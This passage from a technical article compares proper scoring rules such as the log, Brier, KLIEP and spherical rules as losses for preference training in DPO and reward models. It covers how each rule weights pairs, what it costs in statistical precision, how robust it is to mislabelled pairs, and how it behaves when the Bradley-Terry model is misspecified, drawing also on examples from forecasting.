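| Brier | 0.3% | 11% | 83% | 6% | 0.02% |

Two pairs account for almost half of the update under KLIEP and almost none of it under the Brier rule. If their labels are correct, training with the Brier rule does almost nothing to correct the model's worst mistakes. But if an annotator clicked the wrong button on both, almost half of the KLIEP update goes toward fitting labeling errors.

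The Brier pull on a preferred response is 2q(1 − q)². It peaks at q = 1/3, where the margin is −0.69, and falls on either side. The drop above 1/3 is as expected, since a pair the model already predicts well needs little correction. As q falls below 1/3, the error, 1 − q, keeps growing, but the weight on it, 2q(1 − q), shrinks faster.

Four of the five weights have the form [q(1 − q)]^α, up to constant factors, with α equal to −1 for KLIEP, −½ for exponential, 0 for log and 1 for Brier. Buja and colleagues show that such a loss is convex in the margin exactly when α lies between −1 and 0. Convexity means that the gradient's pull never weakens as the preferred response falls further behind, whereas for every positive α the pull eventually weakens. KLIEP is at the lower edge of the convex range. Its pull on a correctly predicted pair levels off at 1 instead of falling to zero, so the loss has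 no lower limit. In 2005 Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed scoring rule with no lower limit.

Buzas explains the exponential loss's sensitivity to large errors in terms of standardised residuals. The standardised residual is the error y − q divided by √(q(1 − q)), the standard deviation of an outcome with probability q. The loss e^(−z/2) equals the absolute value of this residual. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of q = 0.01, the outcome is about 9.95 standard deviations from the prediction, so the loss is about 9.95.

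These differences take time to appear in DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair has a margin of zero at initialisation, when the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a pull of ½. The other losses in the table also weight all pairs equally then, and the first plain gradient step on a given batch has the same direction under all of them. When a pair's margin reaches 1 in either direction, its Brier weight is 79% of the starting value and its KLIEP weight is 127%. At a margin of 3, the figures are 18% and 553%. A short run that barely moves the margins should therefore produce similar models under any of these losses, once the learning rates match.

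### Weights added by hand

A developer can also keep the logistic loss and multiply it by a separate weight for each pair. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimization (WPO) as giving more weight to pairs that are more compatible with the current policy. This is meant to make an old dataset behave more like fresh samples. A scoring rule's weight, w(q), depends only on the margin, so two pairs with the same margin get the same weight even if the policy would often write the responses in one pair and never those in the other.

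WPO treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, an operation called stop-gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking the weight instead of improving the prediction. For example, multiplying the logistic loss by 2q(1 − q) with stop-gradient gives exactly the Brier gradient. Without stop-gradient, the loss for a win by the first response becomes −2q(1 − q) log q, which approaches zero as q does. Gradient descent would then lower q further if it started below about 0.24, even though the first response won.

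### Batches, and the parameter λ

Kim and colleagues prove that the gradient for a single pair has the same direction under every loss in their family. Each recorded win raises the winner's margin, and the convex function h that defines the loss affects only the size of the step. But training sums the gradients of many pairs, and changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the sum.

Suppose raising one parameter raises the margin of the preferred response in pair A and lowers it by the same amount in pair B. If the model's probability q for the preferred response is 0.01 in A and 0.5 in B, the logistic loss has gradients of size 0.99 and 0.5 with respect to the two margins, so gradient descent raises the parameter. The Brier loss has gradients of size about 0.02 and 0.25, so gradient descent lowers the parameter.

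Kim and colleagues designed their scaled Basu's power (SBA) family to make this weighting adjustable. They write the gradient in terms of the ratio R = e^(−z), which can mislead a reader used to margins. In that form the logistic gradient has size 1/(1 + R), which grows as the model becomes more confident in the preferred response. But R itself hardly moves once it is near zero. Multiplying by R converts the figure to the pull on the margin, which shrinks as in the table above. For SBA the same conversion gives a pull of

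[e^(−(λ+1)z) + e^(λz)]/4.

The factor of 4 makes the pull ½ at a margin of zero, as in DPO, so a developer can change λ without retuning the learning rate for the start of training.

| Pull on the margin | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, for comparison | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| λ = −½ (exponential on z/2) | 4.97 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
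| λ = 0 (KLIEP, rescaled) | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| λ = ½ | 246 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| λ = 1 (LSIF, rescaled) | 2,450 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 25 |

Raising λ above −½ shifts weight towards confident pairs, including those where the model is confidently wrong. At λ = 1, a pair with q = 0.99 pulls about 50 times as hard as an undecided one, although the model already predicts it almost perfectly. The extra weight doesn't move the optimum. If annotators split 99–1, the 99 majority labels pull the margin up by about 25 each and the single minority label pulls it down by 2,450, so the two sides cancel. When the dataset has only one label for the pair, however, the minority label will usually be missing and the margin keeps growing. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, larger values of λ produced a wider spread of reward margins.

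The paper describes the gradient at λ = −½ as closely resembling DPO's. This is true for small margins, but at q = 0.01 and q = 0.99 the pull is five times DPO's. No other λ would bring it closer, because −½ gives the smallest pull in the family at every margin. The paper's summarisation runs and tests on larger models used this setting.

Kim and colleagues found that gradients sometimes became very large when R was too small. In the Pythia runs, they kept R from falling below 0.01, which corresponds to q = 0.99. An ordinary clipping function passes no gradient beyond its limit, so a preferred response stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches that limit. In the runs that extended SimPO, they also capped R at 30 or 100, which stops the worst errors from contributing to the gradient.

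## Limited data: how much precision each loss gives

Weighting the training pairs differently may not change the optimum with infinite data, but it affects how close a model trained on finite data gets to that optimum. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the labels are clean, the log rule gives the most precise large-sample estimates of any proper scoring rule. The Brier rule may need only slightly more data than the log rule to match its precision, or several times as much, depending on how widely the margins vary.

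### When every rule gives the same answer

The log, Brier and spherical rules all gave a fitted probability of 0.7 for the earlier pair with seven wins in ten labels. Strictly proper rules always agree in this way when the model is saturated, meaning that it can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Dawid and Musio explain that minimising a total score is the same as minimising the rule's divergence between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, that divergence is zero only when the two match. Since the rules all give the same estimate, they also give the same precision. With p = 0.7 and ten labels, the fitted probability has a standard error of 0.14 whichever of these rules the developer uses.

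A reward model can be saturated even when pairs have a response in common. Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and B with C ten times, but never A with C. The model has two reward differences to set and two frequencies to match, so it matches both. Ten comparisons of A with C add a third frequency but no free parameter, because A's margin over C is the sum of the other two margins. If the first-named response in each pair wins seven of its ten comparisons, the log rule gives fitted probabilities of 0.640, 0.640 and 0.760, and the Brier rule gives 0.646, 0.646 and 0.769. Even when annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the frequencies in a small sample rarely fit it exactly, so the two rules usually give slightly different results.

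### Regularisation and the scale of the loss

With regularisation, the two rules can give different fitted probabilities even on a single pair. For the pair with seven wins out of ten, adding a penalty of 0.05z² to the average loss to discourage large margins lowers the fitted probability from 0.7 to 0.642 under the log rule and to 0.608 under the Brier rule.

Most of this gap is a matter of units. At a margin of zero the Brier loss pulls half as hard as the log loss, so the same penalty holds it back twice as much. Doubling the Brier loss brings its fitted probability up to 0.638. Early stopping works similarly: with the same learning rate, the first steps under the Brier loss are half as long, and a run that stops early leaves the margin closer to zero. (DPO's β is not a penalty of this kind, because the margin can still take any value.)

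The scale of the loss also matters in theory. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares the log and Brier losses for a learner with a fixed "learning friction", a cost that limits how informative its predictions become. The log loss's entropy curve has a curvature of 1/(q(1 − q)), which exceeds the Brier loss's curvature of 2 at every q, so telling pairs apart lowers the expected log loss by more. Under the paper's conditions, training on the log loss therefore produces more widely spread predictions, which are at least as useful for any later decision.

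According to the paper, rescaling a loss can also overturn such a comparison. Doubling the Brier loss raises its curvature to 4. The log rule's curvature is also 4 at q = 0.5 and higher everywhere else, so the result still holds. At four times the original scale, the Brier loss has the higher curvature for every q between 0.15 and 0.85, so neither loss has the higher curvature at every q.

### The variance of a minimum-score estimate

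When pairs share parameters, the choice of rule affects precision, and rescaling cannot undo the effect. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) gives the variance of an estimate that minimises a total score. The result is easiest to follow with a single parameter θ.

Let g be the rate at which a pair's margin changes with θ. The slope of the pair's loss in θ is then −(y − q) · w(q) · g, the error times the weight function times g. At the true θ, q equals p and this slope averages zero. In a sample of n pairs the labels are random, so the slopes add up to something other than zero. Their sum has variance nJ, where

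J = average of w(p)² · p(1 − p) · g².

The minimum lies where θ has moved far enough to cancel this random sum. Moving θ by one unit changes the sum by about nK, where

K = average of w(p) · p(1 − p) · g².

The error in the estimate is therefore roughly the random sum divided by nK, and its variance is J/(nK²). With several parameters, J and K become matrices and the variance is K⁻¹JK⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because J sits between two copies of K⁻¹.

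The log rule has w = 1, so J and K are equal and the variance is 1/(nK). K is then the Fisher information, the usual measure of how much information a dataset contains about a parameter. Fitting with the log loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, and 1/(nK) is its standard variance.

No other weight function does better. To see why, count each pair in proportion to its information, p(1 − p)g², and write ⟨w⟩ for the average weight under that count. Dividing a rule's variance by the log rule's gives

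⟨w²⟩ / ⟨w⟩².

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the ratio is at least 1. It equals 1 only if w is the same for every pair that carries information about θ. To reach a given precision, the rule needs the log rule's number of labels multiplied by this ratio. Multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. If all the margins have the same size, every rule in the earlier table of weights is as precise as the log rule, because w varies only with the size of the margin.

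When a model has many parameters, the log rule also estimates every combination of them, such as the margin of a new pair, at least as precisely as any other rule does.

The log rule keeps this advantage under a different link, provided the link is the true one. According to *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016), canonical links, which make w constant, avoid both non-convexity and inflated variance. But a constant w doesn't guarantee full precision. IPO's squared loss has a constant w and a straight-line link, q = (1 + z)/2. Suppose the true probabilities lie on that link, with z = θx, θ = 1 and x equal to 0.2 or 0.9 equally often. The squared loss then needs 15% more data than the log loss with the same link to reach the same precision, because it gives every error the same weight although labels on the 60–40 pairs are much noisier than labels on the 95–5 pairs.

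### An example with one parameter

Suppose a reward model scores each response with a checklist and multiplies that score by a single trainable number θ. The margin between two responses is z = θx, where x is the first response's checklist score minus the second's. Let x be 1 or 4 equally often, and let the true θ be 1. The first response then wins with probability 0.731 when x = 1 and 0.982 when x = 4.

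With n pairs of each kind, a developer could estimate θ from either group alone. The estimate from the x = 1 pairs has a variance of 5.09/n, and the estimate from the x = 4 pairs has a variance of 3.54/n. The x = 4 pairs are more informative, even though their outcomes are very predictable, because a change in θ moves their margins four times as far. In large samples, fitting the model to all the data is equivalent to averaging the two estimates with weights that depend on the loss.

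| Loss, with the sigmoid link | Weight on the x = 1 estimate | Weight on the x = 4 estimate | Variance × n | Data needed, relative to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 41% | 59% | 2.09 | 1 |
| Exponential on z/2 | 17% | 83% | 2.57 | 1.23 |
| KLIEP | 6% | 94% | 3.15 | 1.51 |
| Brier | 89% | 11% | 4.04 | 1.93 |
| Spherical | 94% | 6% | 4.50 | 2.16 |

The log rule gives the best weights, which are inversely proportional to the two variances. The Brier rule gives almost no weight to the more informative pairs, so it needs about 1.9 times as much data as the log rule. KLIEP gives those pairs too much weight and loses most of the information in the x = 1 pairs.

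Among designs with equal numbers of pairs at x = 1 and at one larger x, this one is close to the worst for the Brier rule. If the larger x is 2 instead of 4, the Brier rule needs 10% more data than the log rule instead of 93% more, because the two weights differ much less. If it is 8, the Brier rule needs 11% more, because pairs that the first response wins 99.97% of the time provide little information about θ under any rule. The Brier rule can need even more data when the numbers are unequal, for example 3.3 times as much as the log rule if 89% of the pairs have x = 4.

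Differences of this size may barely show in the model's predictions. With 100 pairs of each sort, the standard error of θ is 0.14 under the log rule and 0.20 under the Brier rule. For a new pair with x = 2, whose true probability is 0.88, the typical error in the predicted probability is 3 percentage points under the log rule and 4 under the Brier rule. The model picks the wrong response only if its estimate of θ is negative, which would require the estimate to be off by seven standard errors under the log rule or five under the Brier rule. A test that counts only how often the model picks the preferred response would show no difference between the rules.

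With a large sample and a correct model, log loss is the better training loss even for a developer who will judge the model by its Brier score. Close to the true θ, the excess loss under any smooth proper rule grows with the square of the error in θ, so the estimate with the lowest variance has the lowest average excess loss under every such rule. In this example, the log-trained model's excess Brier loss on new pairs averages about half that of the Brier-trained model.

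The choice of measure matters more in small samples. *Proper Scoring Rules* splits an estimate's expected divergence from the truth into variance, the spread around a central prediction, and bias, the distance from that central prediction to the truth. The central prediction is the average of the predicted probabilities under the Brier rule, but under the log rule it comes from averaging the margins. If two equally likely training samples lead to predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 for a pair with p = 0.7, the central prediction is 0.7 under the Brier rule, which has no bias, and 0.75 under the log rule, which has some.

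### Trading precision for robustness

Gneiting and Raftery see the attraction of other rules in the freedom to tailor the score to the problem. Often the reason for using them is robustness to bad data. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, study a family of losses that runs from log to Brier. For a yes-or-no outcome with a sigmoid link, their weight function is

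w(q) = q^a · (1 − q) + q · (1 − q)^a,

where a = 0 gives the log rule and a = 1 the Brier rule. *Robust tests for log-logistic models based on minimum density power divergence estimators* (2025) describes the log end of the family as the most efficient and the least robust.

A small step away from the log rule loses little precision. In the θx example, setting a = 0.1 raises the amount of data needed by 2%, a = 0.25 by 13% and a = 0.5 by 45%. Ghosh and Basu report the same pattern for models of counts. In simulated datasets with 50 observations, the estimated efficiency relative to maximum likelihood was 98% to 99% at a = 0.1. At a = 1 it ranged from 36% to 68%, depending on the design. They calculated these figures from the large-sample variance formula, so the simulations don't test whether the formula is accurate with 50 observations.

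The loss of precision at the Brier end of the family depends on the problem, and in some problems it is small. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) concerns life tests, in which engineers raise the stress on a batch of products and count the failures at intervals. In its running example, the quadratic score, which generalises the Brier rule to several outcomes, has efficiencies of 0.916 and 0.956 for the two parameters, so it needs only 9% and 5% more data than maximum likelihood for the same precision.

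### Small samples

The variance formula is a large-sample approximation. *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules* (2017) notes that first-order approximations of this kind have proved inaccurate in several examples. This can happen in the θx model. At x = 4, the first response has a 70% chance of winning all of 20 pairs, and still a 16% chance of winning all of 100. If it does, the estimate of θ from those pairs alone goes to infinity, whereas the formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve.

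Suppose the first response wins 15 of the 20 pairs at x = 1. If it also wins all 20 pairs at x = 4, the estimate of θ is 1.25 under the log rule and 1.11 under the Brier rule. If it instead wins 19 of the 20 pairs at x = 4, the log estimate falls to 0.82 and the Brier estimate only to 1.04. In both datasets the Brier estimate is closer to the true value of 1.

Other outcomes favour the log rule, so Brier isn't necessarily the better choice even at this sample size. If the first response wins only 12 of the 20 pairs at x = 1 and all 20 at x = 4, the log estimate is 0.89 and the Brier estimate is 0.68. The log rule uses the x = 4 pairs to correct for an unluckily low win count at x = 1. But a single label can move the log estimate a long way, which is reasonable if the label reflects a real preference and harmful if the annotator misclicked.

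### What changes with large networks

The formula also assumes that the model is correct, that training reaches the minimum, and that there are many more labels than parameters. A fully trained language model doesn't meet these conditions, but a reward model that trains only one linear layer on frozen features could come close, because it is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. With a correct model, d parameters and n labels, the expected excess log loss is about d/(2n), which is 0.00005 for one parameter and 10,000 labels. With billions of parameters and the same labels, the formula gives a meaningless answer because the matrix K has no inverse and many parameter settings fit the labels equally well.

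Learning theory replaces the variance formula with upper bounds that hold for a whole class of networks. Wills and colleagues derive one for DPO with the reward of every response clipped to lie between −B and B. With probability at least 95%, the excess log loss is no larger than the sum of four terms. One is for the limited size of the network, and another is for preferences that no set of rewards can represent. The other two depend on the number of pairs, n. One of them is eight times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the class can match random signs, and the last is

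2M · √(log(40)/(2n)), where M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

A larger network reduces the first term but can increase the complexity. The theorem does not resolve this trade-off, so it does not determine how many pairs a network of a given size needs.

The bound is loose even if we count only its last term. With B = 2 and 10,000 pairs, that term is 0.11, about 2,000 times the average excess loss of the correct one-parameter model. Wills and colleagues also convert excess log loss into accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference model does. An excess of 0.11 guarantees only that accuracy is within 47 percentage points of the best possible. With a million pairs, the guarantee improves to 15 points, still without counting the other three terms.

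M is the largest loss that a single pair can produce, and it grows with B because the log loss has no ceiling. The Brier loss never exceeds 1. Applying the same argument to it gives a last term of 0.027 for 10,000 pairs, which guarantees accuracy within 33 points of the best. Brier looks better than log by this measure, whereas log did better in the θx example. The two results are consistent because an upper bound limits how badly training can go but doesn't measure how well it usually goes. A loss with a smaller ceiling can therefore have a tighter guarantee and still give less precise estimates.

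Some recent bounds depend on the same kind of ceiling. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which analyses a more cautious variant of DPO, limits the margin to B, so the loss on a pair is at most log(1 + e^B). For a full ranking of k responses, the loss is at most log(k!) + Bk. With B = 4, these limits are 4.0 for a pair and 19.2 for a ranking of four. The paper then uses a localised analysis, which concentrates on predictors already close to the best one. Because their losses differ little from the best predictor's, chance affects the comparison less. If the class of policies is simple enough near the optimum, the error bound shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

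## When the preference model is wrong: the loss decides which errors remain

If a preference model can't represent the annotators' preferences, more data will make its estimates more precise but won't correct this error. With unlimited labels, the model learns the closest probabilities it can produce, but each strictly proper scoring rule measures closeness with a different divergence. The log and Brier rules therefore lead to different rewards, and sometimes to different top-ranked responses.

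### Why one reward per response is often not enough

Disagreement among annotators can by itself make the Bradley-Terry model wrong. Suppose half the annotators care only about accuracy and half only about tone. Response A is more accurate than B but has the same tone, and B has a better tone than C but the same accuracy. Annotators choose the better response 98% of the time when the two differ on the quality they care about, and otherwise choose at random. The pooled probabilities are 0.74 for A over B, 0.74 for B over C and 0.98 for A over C. Bradley-Terry fits each group perfectly, but from the first two pooled probabilities it predicts 0.89 for the third.

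*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, the assumed model of the labels and the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem because it does not determine whose preferences count.

Pooling can even produce a cycle. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some set of rewards matches every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. For a Bradley-Terry model to fit, its rewards must match the size of every majority as well as its direction. The accuracy-and-tone example has no cycle, but Bradley-Terry still doesn't fit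 it.

The network may also be too crude, for instance if its features carry no information about tone. Mislabelled pairs can distort frequencies that would otherwise follow Bradley-Terry.

One remedy, which Tang and colleagues generally recommend, is to replace the rewards with a model that takes both responses together as input and predicts the preference directly. With enough capacity and data, such a model can match every pair's probability, so the strictly proper rules again lead to the same predictions. But it doesn't give each response a single score for a policy to maximise. When the responses have no overall order, Tang and colleagues suggest using another kind of solution, such as a Nash equilibrium between competing policies.

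### Three responses that no rewards can fit

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability only 0.6, and that all three pairs are equally common. (Disagreement alone could not produce these numbers. At least 80% of annotators prefer both A to B and B to C, so if everyone had a consistent ranking, at least 80% would prefer A to C. Some annotators must be judging by different standards in different comparisons.)

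By symmetry, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are a, 0 and −a. The margin is a for A against B and for B against C, and 2a for A against C. Matching the first two pairs requires a = 2.2, which gives A a 99% chance of beating C. Matching the third requires a = 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance of beating B.

Raising a moves the A–C margin twice as fast as each of the other two, so the pulls balance when

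w(q₁) · (0.9 − q₁) = w(q₂) · (q₂ − 0.6),

where q₁ = σ(a), q₂ = σ(2a) and w is the rule's weight function. The log rule has w = 1, so q₁ + q₂ must equal 1.5. The solutions are as follows.

| Loss, with the sigmoid link | a | Predicted A over B (true value 0.90) | Predicted A over C (true value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Exponential on z/2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Log | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
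| Brier | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Spherical | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

All five losses rank the responses A, B, C, but the gap between neighbouring rewards is 2.5 times as large under the spherical rule as under KLIEP. The log rule leaves an error of 0.22 on every pair. The Brier rule leaves 0.14 on A–B and B–C but 0.31 on A–C, because it gives little weight to extreme predictions and the A–C prediction, which has the largest margin, is the most extreme. KLIEP gives extreme predictions a lot of weight, so its smallest error is on A–C.

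Each fit is the best on the loss it minimizes. Averaged over the three pairs, the excess log loss is 0.134 for the log fit and 0.158 for the Brier fit, while the excess Brier loss is 0.048 for the log fit and 0.045 for the Brier fit. In a policy trained with β = 1, the odds of A against C would rise over the reference model by a factor of 4.5 under the log rule and 10 under the Brier rule, whereas the annotators' odds of preferring A to C are 1.5.

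IPO's squared loss gives a = 0.33. As its general property requires, these rewards have the same spacing as the average win rates (75% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C). A developer can therefore interpret the rewards even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, although the rewards no longer determine the probability for any particular pair.

The choice of rule does not always matter when the model is wrong. Bradley-Terry cannot exactly fit the three probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.51, but the log and Brier rules both give a = 0.08. All the weight functions in the table are nearly flat around q = 0.5, so they differ only by a constant factor there. The two rules also agree on the three-annotator cycle, where both give all three responses the same reward.

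*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, the log rule's fitted rewards in this near-even case approach a least-squares fit to the true log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend on how pairs are sampled when the model is wrong, but not when it is correct. In the 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 example, if 80% of the comparisons were between A and C and the rest were split evenly, the log rule's a would fall from 0.76 to 0.29.

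### When the losses rank the responses differently

The rules can also disagree about which response is best. Suppose every annotator has a consistent ranking of three responses, distributed like this:

| Ranking, best first | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 57% |
| B, A, C | 22% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| A, C, B | 1% |

A then beats B with probability 0.58 and C with probability 0.80, and B beats C with probability 0.99. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has a higher average win rate, 70.5% against A's 69%, because almost everyone ranks B above C.

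When all pairs are equally common, the log rule gives B the highest reward, while the Brier rule gives A the highest reward. The log fit predicts that A beats B with probability 0.49, and the Brier fit predicts 0.54.

The log rule's result follows from a general property. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the model can't see, fitting Bradley-Terry by log loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equivalent here to the average win rate. Under the log rule, the gradient for a response's reward is proportional to the sum of the errors p − q over that response's comparisons. This sum is zero at the optimum, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its true average win rate. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the rewards are in the same order as the true average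 win rates. The squared loss gives this order too.

Under the Brier rule, the weighted errors, w(q)(p − q), must add up to zero. The A–B comparison is close and gets nearly full weight, while B's overwhelming win over C gets less than half as much. A's head-to-head lead over B therefore counts for more, and A gets the highest reward. A developer could get the same reversal while keeping the log rule. If A–B comparisons were twice as common as the others, A would again get the highest reward, because the weight function and the sampling frequency multiply the same error.

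Neither ranking is a mistake. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether the winner should be the candidate who beats every rival or the one with the best average. The choice of preference loss determines which one ranks first, without anyone having discussed the question. The Brier rule doesn't consistently favour the majority winner. In the earlier example, where A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each and B beats C with probability 0.99, it gives B the highest reward, as the log rule does.

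### Evidence from economic forecasting

Economists face the same problem when they forecast recessions or loan defaults with a simple formula. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) prove in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* that, under standard conditions, the fitted parameters converge to the values that give the best expected score under the scoring rule used to fit them. When the formula is wrong, these values generally differ between scoring rules.

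To measure the difference, they simulated a million observations from several known probability functions and fitted the wrong model to each. In one case the true probability was σ(√X), with X spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the model was σ(θX). The first column of figures below gives their results, and the predictions are calculated from it.

| Rule | Fitted θ | Prediction at X = 1 (true value 0.73) | Prediction at X = 9 (true value 0.95) |
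|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential on z/2 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Log | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Brier | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.994 |
| Spherical | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.997 |

The order is the same as in the three-response example, and for the same reason. The Brier and spherical rules give a better fit where the outcome is uncertain and a worse fit where it is nearly certain.

These differences matter to people who act on the forecasts. In an example from Elliott and colleagues, a fisherman stays at home if the chance of a storm exceeds 25%, while a restaurant owner sends staff home only if it exceeds 75%. A scoring rule is a weighted sum over such thresholds, so any choice of rule favours some readers over others. In the simulation above, replacing the log rule with the Brier rule changed the decision in up to about 17.5% of cases for readers with high thresholds, and in far fewer for a reader with a threshold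 of 60%.

Elliott and colleagues tested whether a forecaster should train with the rule that will later grade the forecasts, which they call matching, or use the log rule. They fitted each model to only 120 observations and scored it on new ones. Matching won more than half the simulated runs in 13 of 20 combinations of rule and truth. The Brier-trained model had the better Brier score in 75% of runs for one truth, but in only 47% when the truth was σ(√X), because the Brier estimates of θ varied more than three times as widely as the log estimates. The log rule targeted the wrong value of θ for the Brier score, but its greater precision made up for that. All of this evidence comes from simulations with one fitted parameter, so it doesn't indicate how large either effect is in a language model.

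One of their theorems shows that the log rule and an asymmetric rule that puts most weight on low thresholds can lead to the same parameter when the problem is symmetric around zero. Preference data have this symmetry whenever the order of the two responses is arbitrary, since swapping them reverses the sign of the margin and turns p into 1 − p. With a sigmoid link, the asymmetric rule's weights for the two orders then add up to a constant, so its optimum is the same as the log rule's and a developer gains nothing by using it on randomly ordered pairs.

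The log and Brier rules can disagree even with this symmetry, as the three-response example shows. Elliott and colleagues found nearly identical estimates for all six of their rules in a symmetric simulation, but the fitted margins there never exceeded about 0.55, and the weight functions barely vary over that range.

### Overconfident and underconfident errors

We can also compare the rules by which of two opposite errors has the lower expected loss. For example, a pair with p = 0.8 has true log-odds of 1.386, and one model might halve this margin while another doubles it.

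| Excess expected loss when p = 0.8 | Margin halved (q = 0.67) | Margin doubled (q = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.044 | 0.115 |
| Brier | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Spherical | 0.020 | 0.014 |

The underconfident model does better under the log rule, the overconfident one does better under the spherical rule, and the two are almost level under the Brier rule. The rules disagreed in much the same way about the forecasts 0.5 and 0.9 when p was 0.7. A developer who picks between two imperfect reward models by their held-out loss could therefore choose either, depending on the rule.

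Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, found such asymmetries throughout the forecasting of continuous quantities, such as deaths or temperatures. If the true distribution is a bell curve, a forecast with twice the true variance has a lower expected log loss than a forecast with half of it. Under the continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss, which meteorologists often use, the narrow forecast does better. They prove that the CRP loss always favours the narrower of two such forecasts, whatever the shape of the distribution. The excess loss from forecasting the wrong distribution stays the same if forecast and truth are swapped, and doubles if both are made twice as wide. A forecast twice as wide as the truth therefore has exactly twice the excess loss of a forecast half as wide as the truth.

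The choice of loss affects rankings of real forecasters. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of weekly deaths in US states. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher under the log loss than under the CRP loss, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. They also ran a test with 30 climate models. At locations where a model's temperature forecast was too wide, making it too narrow by the same factor improved the average CRP divergence for all 30 models. Where forecasts were too narrow, making them too wide by the same factor improved the log divergence for all 30.

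Their theorems don't carry over directly to preferences, because a yes-or-no forecast has no separate width. The direction of the asymmetry can also change with p. At p = 0.9, the excess Brier loss is 0.023 for the halved margin and 0.008 for the doubled one, so the Brier loss penalizes overconfidence about a third as much as underconfidence.

The paper also weakens the common argument for proper rules that they give forecasters no reason to report anything but their honest belief. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the training distribution exactly but expects the spread of outcomes to change afterwards, by an unknown factor equally likely to widen or narrow it. They show that, for many losses, a forecast slightly wider or narrower than the honest one has a lower expected loss. The honest report is guaranteed to be best only if the forecaster's stated distribution already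 accounts for every way it could be wrong.

### Should the loss be tailored to the use?

A developer whose preference model is wrong might want to choose which errors it makes. Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing the scoring rule to suit the domain, and argue that being strictly proper is not a sufficient reason to use a rule. In one test of the "wisdom of crowds", they compared the average forecast of 624 people with each person's own forecasts of world events. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier rule, but only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that then happens. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change and poor at predicting upheavals.

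Their rules come from a family with ω(t) = t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), where β is unrelated to the β in DPO. They suggest first setting α/(α + β) to the relative penalty for a false alarm, then choosing the size of α + β. The first choice matters more. When they kept α equal to β, as the log and Brier rules do, the average forecast beat just over 80% of individuals every time.

Most of the variation Merkle and Steyvers found therefore comes from asymmetric rules, whose asymmetry has no effect when pairs are in random order. A developer could make the order meaningful, for example by always listing the more cautious response first. An asymmetric rule would then fit some thresholds, such as the point at which a system should prefer a refusal, better than others. However, Merkle and Steyvers scored existing forecasts and did not train any models. Their results show that the choice of rule can change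 which forecaster ranks first, but not that a model trained on a tailored rule would make better decisions.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* argues that training should not take into account how much each kind of error harms the user. The "preferences" in its title are these harms, not annotators' labels. Suppose a false alarm is more harmful than a miss. A developer can weight the log loss differently for each outcome and act whenever the model's output exceeds one half, or train on the ordinary log loss and act whenever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold set by the harm from each error. The two methods would lead to the same decisions if learning required no resources.

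The paper's main theorem is that when learning takes resources, the second method is at least as good for every decision problem of this kind. The reasoning is the same as in its comparison of the log and Brier losses. Weighting the loss reduces the reward for telling cases apart, so the predictions bunch more closely around the average.

For example, suppose the event has a 50% chance overall, and the penalty is 0.7 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a miss, so the user should act when the chance is above 70%. If ordinary training separates cases into those with a 20% chance and those with an 80% chance, the user acts on the second group, and the average penalty is 0.10. If weighted training separates them only into 35% and 65%, the user never acts, the average penalty is 0.15, and changing the threshold afterwards cannot recover the lost distinction.

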